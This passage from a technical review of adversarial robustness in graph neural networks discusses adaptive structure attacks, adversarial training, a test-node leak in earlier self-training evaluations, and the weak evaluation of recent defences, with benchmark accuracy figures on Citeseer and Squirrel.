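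They released their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but passing them all is only weak evidence of robustness. Without the graphs made to defeat it, GNN-SVD would have passed part of this test.

Ngo and colleagues did run one adaptive comparison, using PR-BCD on ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and found only marginal differences. With five changed edges per target on Cora, after training, ElasticGNN misclassified 50.1% of the targets when the attack was optimised against it and 50.4% when it was computed on a GCN. For RobustGCN the figures were 62.9% and 64.9%, and with two changed edges they were 49.3% and 58.0%. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the edges that fool a GCN, so an adaptive attack that does less harm than a transferred one is not at full strength. These results therefore don't show that knowing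 the defence is useless. (One caption in the paper swaps the two labels. If that caption is right, knowing about RobustGCN helped the attacker by up to nine points.)

### Adversarial training as a comparison

Adversarial training, which also helped RUNG, uses an attack to make new changes to the training graph at each step. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out, partly because it needs a clean graph, which a defender against poisoning doesn't have, and partly because its gains so far seemed to come from other techniques.

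*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the second suspicion. Earlier work had combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from those labels. The unlabelled nodes included the test nodes, so the second model had already learned the predictions for them on the clean graph. Most of the reported robustness came from this leak. In such a set-up, a defence could be perfectly robust by storing the clean graph and using it in place of the attacked one.

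Gosch and colleagues removed the test nodes from the training graph and repeated the comparison with adaptive attacks applied after training. The table gives accuracy on Citeseer under PR-BCD.

| Model | Clean | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 72.0% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 72.9% | 61.0% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 55.3% | 45.9% |
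| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.6% | 67.6% | 64.3% |

The Soft Median again beats the GCN under a direct attack, here by 14.6 points at the larger budget. It also beats an adversarially trained GCN. GPRGNN with adversarial training performs best. Unlike a GCN, GPRGNN learns a weight for each distance, so training can shift weight away from the distances the attack corrupts.

That shift can go too far. On a small social network, GPRGNN trained against unrestricted attacks learned to ignore almost all the edges. Gosch and colleagues attribute this to the attack budget, which limits the total number of changes but not the changes at any one node. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six neighbours, so an attacker can replace the entire neighbourhoods of many nodes. Their own attack, LR-BCD, also caps the changes at each node, usually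 at half its degree. Under LR-BCD with a 25% budget on Citeseer, accuracy was 45.3% for the GCN, 61.5% for the Soft Median, and 70.1% for GPRGNN trained against the same attack.

On Squirrel, a graph where few linked nodes share a class, PR-BCD with a 25% budget lowered the GCN's accuracy from 41.9% to 6.9% and that of a normally trained GPRGNN from 40.4% to 15.3%. Adversarial training kept GPRGNN at 28.9%, with a standard error of 9.1 points. That is a large improvement, but MLPs, which ignore edges, scored 27% to 30% on this graph in other studies, so the edges may have contributed nothing after the attack.

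### Testing since 2023

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) extended adaptive attacks to five graph transformers, which replace or supplement neighbour averaging with attention between nodes. Under its gradient attacks on the edges, some of these models were even more fragile than ordinary graph neural networks. Adversarial training with the new attacks was an effective defence.

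Many papers on new defences still test them with attacks that were not designed against them. In *KCES*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025) score each edge by how much its removal changes an estimate of the model's error, and delete the edges with the highest scores. They attacked each graph with Metattack, MinMax, DICE, Nettack or random changes, and then applied the defence. They argue that the score does not depend on the type of attack, but none of these attacks was designed to find harmful edges with low scores.

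*RGDM* (2026) generates extra graph structures and adds them to the training graph. Its main experiments attack the graph before applying the defence, but an additional test lets Metattack change 25% of the edges in the augmented graph. In that test, RGDM's gain over SG-GSR, the defence it builds on, remained statistically significant on every dataset. The test measures whether the extra structures survive tampering after they are generated, but not whether an attacker could change the original graph so that the defence itself generates harmful structures.
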